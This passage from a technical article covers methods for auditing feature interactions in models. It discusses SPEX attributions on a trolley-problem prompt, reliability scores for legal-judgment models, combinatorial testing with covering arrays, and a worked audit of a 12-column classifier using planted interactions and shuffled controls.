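An inventory of interactions is useful for safety when someone can identify the ones that should not be there. *SPEX* gives a small example using a modified trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. The prompt also warns that pulling the lever may strain someone who hasn't stretched. Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly 11.8% of the time. *SPEX* traced some of the errors to words in the warning, including a three-way interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Removing the warning raised accuracy to 20.8%. This supports the finding that the warning misleads the model, but it doesn't test the three-way interaction, because the whole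 sentence was deleted.

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), from the Shanghai Jiao Tong group, applies such a check to legal judgments. It extracts AND and OR interactions from four language models: general-purpose versions of Qwen2.5-14B and DeepSeek-R1, and two legal models, SaulLM-7B for English and BAI-Law-13B for Chinese. The study counts an interaction effect as reliable if it agrees with human knowledge of the law, and each model's score is the proportion of its effects that are reliable.

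The score can reveal that a model reaches the right verdict for a bad reason, which a test of verdicts alone would miss. However, it does not measure whether the model lacks interactions that a correct judgment requires. Suppose a case depends on an assault and on evidence of self-defence. A model whose only interaction links the defendant to the assault scores 1 because that interaction is sound, even though the model does not use the evidence of self-defence. To detect such omissions, the experts would have to list the required interactions before seeing the model's, then count how many the model uses. The scores should also come from several fits, because fits of AND and OR interactions can differ between runs on the same sentence.

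Expert review is also weak because people can find a reason for almost any combination of words. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, recommend blind review with negative controls. They describe a study of heart disease in which an algorithm proposed interactions between genes. Biologists reviewed these proposals mixed with middle-ranked and random interactions, without knowing which were which. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of five proposals. A legal audit could similarly mix random sets of phrases from each case into the list that experts review.

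By this standard, SPEX has weak support. Sanchez and Yu, who also co-wrote the SPEX paper, find that it partly meets three of their five levels of evidence and does not address the other two, a shared understanding of its output and tests of new predictions. In the HotpotQA experiments, SPEX's strongest interactions mostly involved sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. But the annotators marked individual sentences, not combinations, and a single marked sentence counts as a perfect match. The result shows that SPEX finds relevant sentences, but is weak evidence that it finds the right combinations.

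### Lessons from software testing

Software engineers have long faced the same problem of having too many combinations to test. A program may work with each setting separately but fail when two or three are combined. *Combinatorial testing* checks every combination of values for every group of t settings, using as few tests as possible. The list of tests is called a *covering array*.

For three on-or-off settings and t = 2, four tests are enough: one with every setting off, and one for each of the three ways to turn exactly two on. Together, these tests include all four combinations of every pair of settings. With 20 settings, eight tests can cover every pair.

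Testing only small combinations of settings works if most failures involve few settings. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) reports a finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that combinations of at most four to six settings can trigger all failures. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of software failures. These figures include only failures that someone discovered, so they may undercount failures that need many settings.

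A covering array guarantees coverage only for combinations of up to t settings. The four tests in the example never turn on all three settings at once, so they would miss a failure that requires all three. Each test also turns on an even number of settings, so the tests would miss any failure that appears only when the number is odd. Testers usually add random tests for this reason, according to the 2019 paper.

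In machine learning, the settings become features of the data, such as weather, lighting and type of vehicle. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines coverage as the share of valid t-way combinations that appear in a dataset. Continuous features must first be divided into a few ranges. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) compares two datasets by the combinations that appear in one but not the other. This suits a gap audit because it can list combinations that will occur in use but are missing from the training data.

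Coverage describes only the data, so a model can be trained on every combination and still fail to learn the interaction. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) notes that other researchers have criticised the use of coverage in deep learning. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that existing methods aim for varied tests but do not model how interactions affect a network's behaviour.

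The NIST findings may not apply to neural networks either. In ordinary software, a combination that triggers a fault usually does so every time, so one test reveals it. An image classifier may recognise one lorry in fog and miss the next, because "lorry" and "fog" leave most of the image unspecified. An audit therefore needs many images of each combination.

Covering arrays also change how often each combination occurs. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) tested an object detector on images chosen to cover combinations of two, three and four classes, and concluded that such tests will never reproduce the developer's quality figures. One likely reason is that a covering array gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones. Such a test can show where a model fails, but it can't measure how often the model will fail in use.

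### A worked audit of a small classifier

Suppose a small network must combine the medical-record and department rules from the previous section, given 12 columns of zeros and ones. Three columns hold the conditions for release, and two hold the departments of the staff member and the file, which must match. The other seven should make no difference. The correct log odds are +3 for release and −3 for refusal.

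**Variables and baseline.** The auditor treats all 12 columns as variables that can be masked and uses log odds as the output. The audited request has a one in every column, and masking sets a column to zero. As with the 12-column table proposed earlier, all 4,096 masked versions are ordinary inputs with known correct answers. Repeating the analysis with one as the masked value uses the same 4,096 outputs, so any conclusion that changes depends on the baseline, not on the network.

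**Finding the gap.** The correct scores contain only four AND interactions:

| Variables | Effect |
|---|---|
| Three conditions | +6 |
| Three conditions and the staff department | −6 |
| Three conditions and the file department | −6 |
| All five | +12 |

AND interactions are additive, so the auditor can subtract the network's 4,096 scores from the correct ones and extract interactions from the difference. If the network has learned the three conditions but ignores departments, the extracted interactions are exactly the last three rows of the table, which make up the missing rule.

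The auditor should also count wrong decisions, since a network can lack an interaction and still decide correctly. Here the network wrongly releases 256 of the 4,096 possible requests. It decides almost 94% of them correctly, so a test of overall accuracy could easily make it look acceptable.

With 12 variables, the auditor can examine every set order. The threshold for counting an effect as real should rise with order, because the noise does. Suppose each score differs by about 0.2 between networks trained from different starting weights, and these differences are independent. The typical error is then 0.6 for an interaction of three variables, 1.1 for five and 12.8 for all 12. The missing effect of +12 among five variables is well above the noise, but an effect of the same size among all 12 would be indistinguishable from it. For context order, the auditor should report J(m) together with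 the unnormalised strength A(m) and the average absolute interaction in single contexts.

The auditor plants interactions in the seven irrelevant columns in two ways. The first is to add an interaction directly to the table of scores, such as +4 when three of these columns are all one. This tests whether the search method can find it. Exact extraction always will, but ProxySPEX, which uses about 340 of the 4,096 outputs, may not. The second is to add the interaction to the training labels and train a new copy of the network, which tests whether the network learns it. If the method finds an interaction in the altered table but not in the retrained copy, the network probably failed to learn it.

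The planted rules should include ANDs and parities of two, three and six columns. Among 10,000 random training rows, only about 156 satisfy an AND of six, compared with 2,500 for an AND of two. The auditor therefore has to add rows until the rules have similar numbers of examples, or a rule will look hard to learn just because it has few examples.

As a random-function control, the auditor shuffles the network's scores among requests that have the same number of ones and repeats every calculation, perhaps 100 times. Shuffling preserves the average score at each level of masking but removes any dependence on particular columns. If the shuffled scores produce an equally deep dip in J(m), or equally large effects at high orders, then that dip or those effects in the original scores are not evidence of anything the network learned.

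If a model has hundreds of variables, the auditor can't compute the full table, but can still check any rule that an expert can state. For a rule that requires ten conditions, a first check takes 11 requests, one that meets all ten conditions and ten that each lack a different one. Repeating these requests with different values for the other variables shows whether the model applies the rule consistently.
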